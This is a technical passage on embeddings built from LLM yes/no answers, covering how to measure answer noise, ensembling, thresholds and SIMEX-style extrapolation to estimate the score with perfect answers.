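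A 1 now means that the question is relevant to the text, not that the answer is yes, so more accurate answers can't explain this improvement. The question "Does the scan show a blocked artery?" would probably get a 1 for a report of a scan that showed no blockage, since both are about the same thing. That may help retrieval, but it would mislead a doctor who read the 1 as a yes.

The threshold has a similar effect. Oda and colleagues found that scores on all three tasks peaked at a threshold of about 0.3 and fell gradually at higher thresholds. The plateaus calculated above are for 0.5, so lowering the threshold to count more answers as yes would probably close some of the remaining gap.

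The classifiers in CQG-MBQA take AnglE embeddings as input, and Sun and colleagues confirm in their appendix that the AnglE reference score comes from the same model file, UAE-Large-V1. Oda and colleagues also use that encoder and take their AnglE scores from Sun and colleagues. The gap to AnglE is therefore what the system loses when it turns an AnglE vector into yes/no answers and compares those answers by cosine similarity.

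Yes/no entries don't have to lose much. Suppose that, instead of readable questions, each entry recorded whether the AnglE vector pointed towards or away from a randomly chosen direction. For two vectors at an angle θ (in radians), the chance that an entry matches is

1 − θ/π

With 13,914 random directions, the share of matching entries would estimate this chance with a standard error of at most 0.5/√13,914, or about 0.004. Ranking sentence pairs by that share would give nearly the same order as ranking them by AnglE's own cosine, so the similarity score should be close to 85.93. Oda and colleagues' 13,914 readable questions give 79.27.

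The number of yes/no entries therefore doesn't explain why the readable version trails. Its questions divide texts very unevenly, whereas a random direction isn't inherently biased toward either answer. In Sun and colleagues' held-out data, GPT-4o-mini answered yes only about 12% of the time, and the many questions to which two texts both get a no add nothing to their cosine similarity. The questions may also miss distinctions that AnglE makes, and the classifiers may answer some of them wrongly. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

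## Improving the answerer with stronger models and ensembles

A researcher can get better answers for an answer-quality curve by switching to a stronger model or combining several answers to each question. The curve's horizontal axis needs a measure of answer quality, and the obvious measure, the percentage of correct answers, can be very misleading.

### Why 96% accuracy can be poor

Suppose one of the retailer's questions is whether a complaint mentions a fire, which is true of 2% of complaints. The answerer has a *flip rate* of 4%, meaning that each answer has a 4% chance of being the opposite of the correct one. For 10,000 complaints, the results would be:

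| | Answered yes | Answered no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a fire | 192 | 8 | 200 |
| Doesn't mention a fire | 392 | 9,408 | 9,800 |
| Total | 584 | 9,416 | 10,000 |

The answers are 96% accurate, but only 192 of the 584 yes answers (33%) are correct. A model that always answered no would be 98% accurate, yet it would miss every question whose correct answer is yes.

The correlation between the answers and the truth is a better measure. For yes/no answers it is

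(P(both yes) − P(true yes) × P(answered yes)) / (SD of truth × SD of answers)

where a yes/no variable that is yes with probability *p* has a standard deviation (SD) of √(p(1 − p)). In the fire example this gives (0.0192 − 0.02 × 0.0584) / (0.140 × 0.234) = 0.55. If half of the complaints mentioned a fire, the same flip rate would give 0.92. The square of the correlation is the answer's *reliability*, the share of its variance that reflects the true property and not random error. It is 0.30 for the rare question and 0.85 for the common one.

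The 96% agreement between CQG-MBQA's classifiers and GPT-4o-mini needs the same caution. GPT-4o-mini answered yes only about 12% of the time in Sun and colleagues' test, so always answering no would have agreed with it about 88% of the time. The classifiers answered yes in 97% of the cases where GPT-4o-mini did, but GPT-4o-mini had answered no in 26% of the cases where they answered yes. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.82 between the two sets of answers.

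Yes answers are probably rarer in ordinary use than in this test, where half of the texts for each question came from the cluster that the question describes, 30% from neighbouring clusters and 20% from the whole corpus. If only 2% of the true answers were yes and the classifiers made errors at the same rates, about 30% of their yes answers would be right, much as in the fire example. The real figure may be higher, because the test included many texts from neighbouring clusters, which are the easiest to get wrong.

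GPT-4o-mini's mistakes add to the classifiers' errors. If its answers had a correlation of 0.80 with the truth, and the classifiers deviated from those answers at random, the classifiers' correlation with the truth would be 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.66.

### Checking answers against people, repeats and other models

The most direct check is to have people answer a sample of the questions. A random sample is wasteful for a rare property, because 200 complaints would include only about four that mention a fire. A better approach is to label 100 complaints for which the model answered yes and 100 for which it answered no, then weight the results by how common each answer is. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which sorted news about political pressure on the US central bank into three categories, oversampled the rarer ones for this reason.

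Missed yeses remain hard to measure. In the fire example, only 8 of the 9,416 no answers are wrong, so a sample of 100 will usually contain none. If it did contain a wrong no, that complaint would stand for 94 others, and the estimated share of fires found would fall from 100% to 67%. Labelling extra complaints where a second model said yes will find more of the missed yeses, but not those that both models miss.

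Human labels contain errors too. If a labeller gets 10% of the answers wrong, independently of the model, a perfect model would agree with the labels only 90% of the time, and a model with a 4% flip rate would agree 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 87% of the time. Extending the answer-quality curve to 100% agreement would therefore go past the point where the answers are perfect and overestimate the noise loss.

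Labelling error can be much worse than this. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between labellers, and is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that people's highest alpha on evaluative language was 0.38, for deciding whether a text was evaluative at all. In every category of evaluation, Llama and Qwen agreed with the senior researcher more than the linguists in training did. If the trainees' labels were the standard, a model that agreed more with the senior researcher could look worse.

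Researchers sometimes drop the texts on which people disagree, which makes the test easier. In *Jawboning the Fed*, the majority answer of several LLMs matched the human consensus 81% of the time, but the paper warns that requiring at least two of three raters to agree inflates this figure.

Some of these disagreements are over questions with no right answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes/no task from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 LLMs, three PhD students and a group of crowd workers label 100 texts per study. Apart from one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The LLMs also disagreed most on the texts that divided the students, and agreement rose when the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions. If the same holds for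 embedding questions, some of the apparent noise comes from their wording, and a stronger model won't remove it.

A check that needs less compute is to ask the same model the same question twice. If its errors are random and independent, the correlation between the two answers equals the reliability. In the fire example, the two answers would match 92% of the time, but their correlation would be only 0.30. The square root of that is 0.55, the correlation with the truth.

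Repeating a question can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. In Benara and colleagues' tests, LLMs answered yes for most chemistry papers when asked if they were about mathematics research. A model could make that mistake on every repeat, and a model set to give its most likely answer will give nearly the same output each time, whether it is right or wrong. Rewording the question or changing the other questions in the prompt is a harder test, but a misunderstanding can persist through those changes too.

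Comparing different models catches some of these mistakes, but different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. One pair of models, from different companies with no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree, and comparing their answers can't reveal the mistake.

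Kim and colleagues also found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than that model and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. An answer-quality curve built on GPT-4o-mini's answers would have the same bias. An exact copy of GPT-4o-mini would score 100%, and a perfect answerer would score lower because it would be marked wrong wherever GPT-4o-mini was wrong.

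It is probably best to collect human labels for a random sample of questions, and to use repeats and model comparisons to look for problems in the rest. Labelling 200 texts for each of QA-Emb's 674 questions would take 134,800 judgments, while 50 randomly chosen questions would take 10,000. The labellers shouldn't see the model's answers first, because they may accept them without checking. Two people should label some of the texts independently to estimate the human error rate.

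### Moving to a stronger model

To add a point to the curve, the researcher gives every question and text to a new model, using the same prompts, and refits the reader. The horizontal position should be the measured quality of the new answers, such as their average correlation with the human labels. Model size is a poor substitute. In QA-Emb, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B are nearly the same size, but with all 674 questions the average brain-prediction score was 0.105 with Mistral's answers and 0.112 with LLaMA's. Adding worked examples to LLaMA's prompt raised its score to 0.114.

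General tests of question answering aren't a good substitute either. Benara and colleagues tested several LLMs on 54 yes/no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a text contains irony, describes a need to evacuate, or is spam. Average accuracy was fairly high, and GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate than the much smaller models. But the texts averaged more than 50 words and some had over 1,000, while the brain study used ten-word passages and simpler questions. A model's average on the 54 datasets may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the 674 questions.

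The datasets also vary in size and clarity. The smallest has 119 texts, so a measured accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, compared with under 1 point for the largest, which has 10,441 texts. One question is whether a text "is a more objective description of what happened", which can't be answered properly without knowing what the text is being compared with.

Accuracy can also vary within a task. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) had LLMs label sentences from a media-bias dataset as factual, opinion or a mixture. Accuracy against the most common human label ranged from 62.7% for Qwen3-32B to 71.1% for Sonnet 5. The models did relatively well on factual sentences, but differed substantially on opinion and mixed ones. A stronger model might improve the answers to only some of the questions on a list, and the score will barely change if the reader gives those questions little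 weight.

A stronger model may also interpret a question differently. Sun and colleagues give the example of a study that found cocoa improved cognitive function in elderly people. CQG-MBQA answered yes to "Is the research aimed at understanding or treating neurological conditions?", and they treat this as correct because the study is about cognition. A stricter model might answer no, since ordinary ageing isn't a neurological condition. Switching to the stricter model would change what the entry measures, so part of any change in the score would come from the new interpretation rather than from fewer errors.

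A large change in the share of yes answers may mean that the stronger model is interpreting the question differently, especially if nearly all the disagreements go in one direction. To check, the researcher can write out the loose and strict definitions in full and test the stronger model with each. If switching definitions changes the score as much as switching models did, the improvement may have come from the change in definition. The researcher can avoid this problem by settling the definitions before collecting any answers, using disagreements between models to find the vague questions, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend.

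### Averaging several answers

The alternative to a stronger model is to ask several times, or ask several models, and average the answers. Suppose that each answer is the sum of a true part with variance V_T and an independent error with variance V_E. Its reliability is

ρ = V_T / (V_T + V_E)

Averaging *k* answers leaves the true part alone and divides the error variance by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

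ρ_k = V_T / (V_T + V_E / k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it gets longer. If one answer has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8. In the fire example, averaging four independent answers would raise the reliability from 0.30 to 0.63, and the correlation with the truth from 0.55 to 0.80.

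The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of *c*, the error variance of the average is

V_E × (c + (1 − c) / k)

As *k* grows, the second term disappears but *c* × V_E remains, so extra answers can't push the error below that floor. Starting from a reliability of 0.5, the results are:

| Answers averaged | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.5 | Error correlation 0.77 |
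|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The last column uses the average error correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1/0.77 ≈ 1.3 independent ones. Errors may be less correlated on questions about a text, because forecasters also share the errors caused by events nobody could have foreseen.

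Shared errors can also make the answers look much more reliable than they are. If two models' answers each had a true reliability of 0.5 and their errors had a correlation of 0.77, the answers would correlate at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.89. A researcher who took this as the reliability would conclude that the answers were nearly perfect and that the remaining gap was coverage loss. Measuring the error correlation requires comparing both models' answers with labels that are independent of both models.

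In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so they could outvote the ones that were right. An ensemble should therefore have to beat its best member, not just its average one. In QA-Emb, averaging answers from two models and two prompts gave 0.116, only slightly better than the 0.114 of the best single answerer.

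Choosing ensemble members that make different mistakes would help, but Kim and colleagues found that this gets harder as models improve. Models from the same company or of similar size shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

Averaging also changes the format of the answers. Four yes/no answers can average 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the values in between may show that a text is only partly about a subject. If the score rises, the cause could be fewer errors or this extra detail. To separate the two, the researcher can compare a single answer, a majority vote, which is still a yes or no, and the average. Suppose the retailer's embedding scores 77 with one answer per question, 79 with a majority vote and 80 with the average. Fewer errors would account for two points and the extra detail for one.

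Majority voting sometimes beats averaging. In the fire example with three independent answers, the majority vote has a correlation of 0.90 with the truth, compared with 0.75 for the average. About 11% of the complaints that don't mention a fire get at least one mistaken yes, which raises their average from zero to at least a third. The majority vote is still no for nearly all of them. Majority voting also lowers the share of yes answers, here from 5.8% to 2.4%, and this change alone can affect cosine similarity.

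### A smaller model trained to copy the answers

A researcher can also make the answers worse and measure how much the score falls. Benara and colleagues did this more or less by accident while trying to reduce the computation QA-Emb needs. They used distillation, training RoBERTa, a small language model, on 123,203 ten-word passages to reproduce LLaMA-3 8B's answers to all 674 questions at once. RoBERTa's answers matched LLaMA's 88.5% of the time on passages from the two test stories.

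| | LLM answers | Copied answers, yes/no | Copied answers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener 1 | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| Listener 2 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Listener 3 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.142 |
| Average | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.113 |

More than a tenth of the answers changed, but the average score fell by only 0.003. With three listeners, that drop could easily be chance. The drop was smaller when the regression used RoBERTa's probability of a yes instead of a plain yes or no.

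Benara and colleagues suggest that individual errors matter little because each prediction combines many questions and many passages. The test stories have 4,594 passages for 639 brain scans, about seven per scan, and the time delays add passages from earlier scans. If errors were independent, averaging seven answers would reduce the error variance to a seventh. The real reduction is probably smaller, since neighbouring passages share nine of their ten words and an error on one is likely to recur on the next. Combining answers to different questions reduces error in a similar way when several of the questions ask about nearly the same thing.

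This suggests, but doesn't prove, that QA-Emb loses little to noisy answers. The 88.5% measures RoBERTa's agreement with LLaMA, and RoBERTa may have corrected LLaMA in some of the disagreements. A small model trained on thousands of answers can't easily learn random mistakes, so it may smooth them out. But it does learn systematic ones, so if LLaMA always misread a question, RoBERTa would too. The result also may not carry over to sentence similarity, where each text gets only one set of answers and there are no neighbouring passages to average.

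### Where to put the line between yes and no

If an answerer's probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest wrong answers. But Oda and colleagues' scores peaked at a threshold of about 0.3, so the most accurate answers don't necessarily give the best embedding.

Lowering the threshold for a yes can capture similarity that a higher threshold misses. Suppose that two similar articles each have a 35% chance of being about health. At a threshold of 0.5, both get a no, which adds nothing to their cosine similarity. At 0.3, both get a yes, which correctly marks them as similar even if a careful reader would say that neither is about health. Oda and colleagues warn that at very low thresholds, the model's yes answers may no longer match a person's, which would make the embedding less trustworthy as an explanation.

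The best threshold also depends on the questions. Oda and colleagues compared equal numbers of broad and specific questions. At a threshold of 0.3, both kinds did about equally well on sentence similarity. At 0.7, broad questions tended to do better, because the answer to specific ones was no for nearly every text.

Thresholds from different systems aren't directly comparable. Sun and colleagues trained their classifiers to treat a missed yes as 7.5 times as serious as a mistaken one, to make up for the shortage of yeses. With a weight of *w*, a well-fitted classifier that should report a probability *p* reports

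wp / (wp + 1 − p)

instead. This passes 0.5 when *p* is 1/(1 + *w*), or about 12%. CQG-MBQA's default threshold therefore gives a yes to any text with more than a 12% chance of getting one from GPT-4o-mini, which explains why the classifiers miss so few yeses and produce so many mistaken ones.

If every answerer on an answer-quality curve uses the same threshold, a more accurate one could score worse just because its probabilities are lower. The simplest solution is to choose the threshold separately for each answerer by cross-validation.

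### Whether yes and no are too coarse

In *LDIR*, Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) argue that using only 0 and 1 as values greatly limits what an embedding can express. They replace the questions with a few hundred varied example texts, called anchors. Each entry is the cosine similarity between the opaque embeddings of the new text and one anchor, so it can vary continuously.

With AnglE as the opaque model and 500 anchors, the sentence-similarity score is 82.82. CQG-MBQA scores 77.60 with 9,614 questions, and AnglE itself scores 85.93. Wang and colleagues also made a yes/no version with the same anchors by setting the 25 highest values to 1 and the rest to 0.

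| | Graded values | Yes/no values | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 anchors | 81.99 | 71.34 | 10.65 |
| 500 anchors | 82.82 | 75.87 | 6.95 |

The anchors and the opaque model are the same in both columns, so the loss comes from the change of format. A cut-off other than 25 might have reduced it. The loss shrinks as the number of anchors grows, which fits the earlier calculation that thousands of yes/no entries can preserve nearly all of AnglE's similarities if each one divides the texts evenly. Coarse values are therefore a serious problem for a list of a few hundred questions, but are unlikely to be the main limit on a list of ten thousand.

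LDIR is also harder to interpret than a list of questions. An entry of 0.76 shows that a text resembles a particular anchor, but not how, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses some interpretability. A fairer test of the 0/1 format would keep the questions and replace each yes or no with a probability. QA-Emb's distilled version did this and gained only 0.002, though averaging over passages had already turned QA-Emb's yes/no answers into graded values.

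The test would need some care for CQG-MBQA because its classifiers calculate their probabilities from an AnglE vector with 1,024 entries, and a regression might be able to reconstruct most of that vector from 9,614 precise probabilities. The score could then approach AnglE's through differences, such as 0.31 against 0.34, that mean nothing to a person reading the answers. Rounding the probabilities to a few levels with clear meanings, such as "not about health", "partly" and "mainly", would prevent most of this. Any remaining improvement would reduce the coverage loss, not the noise loss, because even a perfectly accurate yes or no can't express "partly".

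## Injecting noise and estimating the score with perfect answers

The distilled model that Benara and colleagues trained probably answered worse than the LLM it copied, but nobody knows by how much. A researcher can instead add a known amount of error by flipping a set share of the stored yes/no answers, then measure how far the score falls. If a few extra errors lower the score by several points, the errors already in the answers may also be lowering it a lot. If the score barely moves, a better answerer is unlikely to help much.

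Flipping the answers doesn't change how the questions are interpreted, unlike switching to a stronger model. It only requires refitting the reader, so it can be done even if no better model exists.

### Flipping the answers

For every entry in the table of answers, the researcher draws a random number between 0 and 1 and flips the answer if the number is below the injected rate, such as 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. The random numbers stay the same at every rate, so an answer flipped at 0.05 is also flipped at 0.10. This makes the differences between rates less noisy, just as nested question lists do. The researcher then refits and retunes the reader, scores it on the test texts, and repeats the procedure with perhaps 20 new sets of random numbers. The curve shows the average score at each injected rate.

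If the system averages answers, as QA-Emb does over neighbouring passages, the flips have to come before the averaging. Otherwise they would do more damage than ordinary errors, which partly average out.

Both the training and the test answers need flips, as research on concept bottleneck models shows. These classifiers first predict named concepts, such as whether a bird has a striped wing, and then predict a label from those concepts alone, so they closely resemble a question-defined representation with a reader. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, explain that a reader trained on correct concepts tends to perform worse when it has to use predicted ones, because it has learned to rely on the concepts too much.

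Noise can seem almost harmless when it is added only during training. *CI-CBM* (2026) added random noise to an image classifier's concept scores during training. Even when the noise was as strong as the signal, accuracy on a standard 100-category image dataset fell only from 68.8% to 67.9%. Random errors largely cancel across the many training examples, but a test text has only its own answers, so its errors can't cancel in this way.

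### How injected errors combine with existing ones

Let e₀ be the flip rate of the original answers and e the injected rate. An answer ends up wrong if it was right and gets flipped, or if it was wrong and doesn't. The total flip rate is therefore

(1 − e₀)e + e₀(1 − e) = e₀ + e − 2e₀e

The last term is there because some flips land on wrong answers and correct them. If 10% of the original answers are wrong, the totals are:

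| Injected rate | Total flip rate | Remaining signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

The last column is 1 − 2 × (total flip rate). To see where it comes from, imagine replacing a share 2e of the answers with coin tosses. Half of the tosses would match the original answer anyway, so a share e of the answers would change. Flipping at rate e therefore has the same effect as keeping a share 1 − 2e of the answers and randomizing the rest. Two independent rounds of errors multiply:

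1 − 2 × (total flip rate) = (1 − 2e₀)(1 − 2e)

The covariance between an answer and anything the reader wants to predict shrinks by the same factor.

Perfect answers would have a total flip rate of zero. Setting the total to zero and solving for e gives

e = −e₀ / (1 − 2e₀)

which is −0.10/0.80 = −0.125 in this example. Nobody can flip a negative share of the answers, so the researcher has to fit a curve to the measured scores and extend it to −0.125.

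### SIMEX

Statisticians have long used the same idea to correct regression coefficients. Cook and Stefanski (1994), in *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models*, applied it to measurements with random error, such as blood pressure readings. Their method, SIMEX, adds increasing amounts of error to the measurements, recalculates the coefficient each time, and extends the trend back to zero error. Kuechenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre (2006), in *A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression*, adapted SIMEX to categorical data, including yes/no answers.

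Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre (2006) tested how well this works in a companion paper, *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX*. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, in which a yes/no predictor had a true coefficient of 1. They flipped 20% of its values and estimated the error rates from small samples with known answers, 50 for each true value. They then extrapolated with a quadratic curve and a log-linear one. On the log-linear curve, each equal increase in error multiplies the coefficient by the same factor.

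| | Average coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1.000 | 0.140 |
| 20% flipped, no correction | 0.569 | 0.130 |
| Quadratic SIMEX | 0.898 | 0.227 |
| Log-linear SIMEX | 0.973 | 0.270 |

Both curves recovered most of the loss but made the estimate much more variable. Adding a second predictor correlated with the first lowered the averages to 0.849 and 0.920. Question lists contain hundreds of correlated predictors, so extrapolations for them could fall short by more.

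The theory behind SIMEX covers coefficients, not scores such as rank correlations. The same steps can be applied to any number calculated from the answers, but the result is right only if the fitted curve has the right shape.

### How the fitted curve can change the verdict

Suppose the retailer's embedding scores 77.0, the opaque reference scores 85, and 10% of the answers are wrong. Injecting flips at rates of 5%, 10% and 20% lowers the embedding's score to 75.4, 73.4 and 68.2. These scores are invented, but their pattern is plausible. The score falls slowly at first because other questions make up for a few errors, then faster as the errors accumulate.

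A straight line comes within half a point of all four scores, and a quadratic fits them exactly. Extended to −0.125, the line gives a perfect-answer score of 83.0 and the quadratic gives 79.3. If the line is right, noise causes 6.0 points of the eight-point gap and the retailer should buy better answers. If the quadratic is right, noise causes only 2.3 points and the retailer should write more questions.

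A simple check is to leave out the score for the untouched answers and predict it from the three noisier ones. The line predicts 78.0, which is one point too high, even though it extrapolates by only 0.05. A log-linear curve predicts 77.5, and the quadratic correctly predicts 77.0. The quadratic wouldn't fit real data so perfectly, and a curve that passes this test could still be wrong when extrapolated further.

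The estimate also depends on the choice of horizontal axis. A quadratic in the logarithm of the remaining signal, which corresponds to the form Küchenhoff and colleagues use, gives 80.2 instead of 79.3. More flexible curves aren't necessarily better. The documentation for an R package, *Implementation of the SIMEX algorithm for measurement error models*, advises against its built-in nonlinear curve because it is numerically unstable.

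The right shape also depends on the reader. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a test in which a model checks completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are correct, so one wrong answer is enough to reject a valid board. With independent errors at rate ε, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷

An error rate of 1% causes 24% of valid boards to be rejected, 5% causes 75%, and 10% causes 94%. The first few percentage points of error cause most of the rejections, so a straight line through the noisier scores would greatly underestimate the score with perfect answers. In the retailer's case, a straight line overestimated it.

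The estimate of e₀ is another source of error. The injected rates are exact, so a wrong e₀ doesn't change the fitted curve, but it changes how far the curve has to extend.

| Perfect-answer score | e₀ = 0.05 | e₀ = 0.10 | e₀ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 79.9 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Log-linear | 79.2 | 81.5 | 84.1 |
| Quadratic | 78.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 |

If people check 200 randomly chosen answers and find 20 errors, the 95% interval for e₀ runs from about 0.06 to 0.14. Over that range, the linear fit gives a perfect-answer score from 80.4 to 86.1. The quadratic fit's estimate varies much less, but only because the curve has nearly reached its peak, and that peak depends on the choice of curve.

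An interval for the perfect-answer score should therefore include the uncertainty in e₀. In the simulations by Küchenhoff and colleagues, the standard deviation of the log-linear estimate was 0.222 when they knew the error rates exactly and 0.270 when they estimated them from the small samples. A bootstrap can include this uncertainty by redrawing the human-checked answers along with the test texts in every round. The researcher should also report the results from two or three curves, since a bootstrap with one curve doesn't show whether another would have been better.

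### Experiments on concept bottleneck models

The most detailed experiments with flipped concepts come from image classification. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) used CUB, which has photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes/no attributes, and AwA2, which has 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. They flipped each attribute label in the training data with a fixed probability, trained a neural network to predict the attributes, and used a linear reader to identify the species or animal.

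| | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, attribute accuracy | 96.5% | 91.6% | 85.4% |
| CUB, species accuracy | 74.3% | 50.4% | 4.0% |
| AwA2, attribute accuracy | 78.5% | 78.1% | 75.3% |
| AwA2, animal accuracy | 86.5% | 82.3% | 41.9% |

On CUB, the model lost almost all its ability to identify birds when attribute accuracy fell by about 11 points. Telling 200 similar species apart requires getting many attributes right at once, and the errors were spread unevenly across attributes. About 23% of the attributes lost more accuracy than average. At a flip rate of 20%, the network's accuracy was 66.5% on these attributes and 99.0% on the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five attributes with the most influence on the prediction were all in the less accurate group.

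The CUB experiment also includes a nearly direct measurement of the perfect-answer score. When Park and colleagues replaced all predicted attributes with the correct labels, the score of the model trained without flips rose from 74.3% to 99.8%. The predicted attributes were 96.5% accurate, yet their errors apparently lowered the score by 25.5 points.

That figure may be too high. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, point out that images in CUB and AwA2 may not match their concept labels. A photograph might be labelled as showing a white belly when a branch hides the belly. If the label reflects what the species usually looks like, it gives the reader information about the answer that isn't in the photograph.

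Correct answers at test time helped less when the model had been trained on flipped labels, because the reader still used the weights it had learned from bad data. With every attribute corrected, species accuracy was 98.4% after training with 10% of the labels flipped, 95.7% with 20%, 89.4% with 30% and 53.1% with 40%. A researcher who gets correct answers only for the test texts could therefore underestimate the perfect-answer score and attribute part of the loss caused by noise to missing questions.

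The flip rates in these experiments can't serve as the horizontal axis of an answer-quality curve. Training on many images made the network robust to much of the noise, so 85.4% of its predictions were still correct when 40% of its training labels were flipped. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also notes that the original CUB labels are very noisy even before any are flipped, because a single non-expert labelled each attribute and had to distinguish features as similar as "red belly" and "rufous belly".

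### Errors that cluster

Real errors tend to occur together, which makes them more harmful than independent flips. Suppose three questions are nearly identical and 10% of the answers to each are wrong. The majority answer is wrong for only 2.8% of texts if the errors are independent, but for 10% if they all fall on the same difficult texts. Injecting independent flips would therefore make the list look more resistant to error than it is, and the extrapolation would probably underestimate the noise loss.

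One remedy is to concentrate the flips on the answers that the model is least sure about. If the model gives a yes the probability p, the researcher can flip that answer with probability

c × min(p, 1 − p)

where c sets the average rate. An answer with p = 0.5 is then ten times as likely to flip as one with p = 0.95. This puts more of the flips on difficult texts, though it misses errors that the model makes confidently. To make several related questions go wrong together, the researcher can also reuse one random number for all of them on the same text.

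Penaloza and colleagues similarly based the noise they added on people's uncertainty. The CUB labellers had rated their confidence in each label from 1 to 4, and the team flipped 10% of the labels with the highest rating, 20% of those with the next, and so on. Species accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.3% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, which is within the margin of error. For a variant that represents each concept with a richer vector, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 70.4%.

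Park and colleagues also tried flipping labels within groups of related attributes, such as those describing wing colour. At high flip rates, this lowered attribute accuracy slightly more than independent flips did, but the pattern was similar. This is mildly reassuring, although the flips were grouped by related attributes rather than by difficult photographs.

### False yeses and missed yeses

A single flip rate is unrealistic for most questions. In a study of tooth decay that Küchenhoff and colleagues analysed, dentists wrongly recorded decay in 1 of 93 healthy teeth (1.1%) but missed it in 5 of 41 decayed ones (12.2%). Correcting for these errors raised the estimated effect of decay in a milk tooth on the neighbouring permanent tooth from 1.203 to 1.378.

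Flipping yes and no answers at equal rates is especially damaging when yes answers are rare, as in the fire example. If 12% of answers are yes, flipping 5% of all answers means that more than a quarter of the resulting yeses are injected errors. A cosine score could then fall sharply even if the answerer hardly ever gives a false yes.

To keep the two kinds of error in proportion, let a be the share of true noes that the model answers yes, and b the share of true yeses that it answers no. The remaining signal is δ = 1 − a − b. For a dose λ, the researcher injects

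false yeses at rate a(1 − δ^λ) / (a + b)

missed yeses at rate b(1 − δ^λ) / (a + b)

A dose of 1 repeats the original error rates. With the dentists' rates, a dose of 0.5 turns 0.6% of noes into yeses and 6.3% of yeses into noes. After a dose of λ, the total signal is δ^(1 + λ), so perfect answers correspond to λ = −1, whatever the two rates are. When the two rates are equal, this matches the earlier formula.

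Each question can have its own a and b while all questions share the same λ, but so many rates are hard to estimate. A rare property may have only a few true yeses in the labelled sample, so it makes sense to group similar questions and estimate one pair of rates for each group.

### Questions that the model always misreads

Extrapolation can't correct for an LLM that misunderstands the question. In the tests by Benara and colleagues, the LLMs that mistook chemistry papers for mathematics research were in effect answering whether the text was quantitative. Injecting flips and extrapolating back would estimate the score with perfectly consistent answers to that question instead of the intended one.

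The algebra also fails in this case, because the LLMs' accuracy was close to 50%, so e₀ is about 0.5 and 1 − 2e₀ is about zero. The injected rate that corresponds to perfect answers, −e₀/(1 − 2e₀), therefore goes to minus infinity.

It helps to estimate the random errors separately. Suppose people find that 10% of the retailer's answers are wrong, and two runs of the same model disagree on 7.7% of answers. If random errors are independent between runs and occur at rate r, the runs disagree at rate 2r(1 − r), so r is about 0.04. The rate of consistent errors is then about 0.065 by the combination formula, because 0.065 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.065 × 0.04 is about 0.10.

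Removing only the random errors means extending the curve to −0.04/0.92 = −0.043, where the quadratic gives 78.1. This estimates the score if the model always gave its usual answer. Correcting the consistent errors might add a lot more or almost nothing, depending on which questions they affect. The only way to find out is to get better answers to those questions.

### Checking the extrapolation against known answers

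The retailer can check the extrapolation against a small set of human answers. It could have people answer 50 randomly chosen questions for 200 complaints, then score the 50-question list once with the model's answers and once with the human answers. The score with human answers directly estimates the perfect-answer score for that list, so the retailer can run the injection experiment on the same list and see whether the extrapolated score agrees.

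If the human answers score much higher than the extrapolation, the model's errors are probably clustered or systematic. The loss from noise on a short list won't match the loss on the full list, because a short list has fewer overlapping questions to make up for an error. Mistakes in the human answers will also make the measured score too low.

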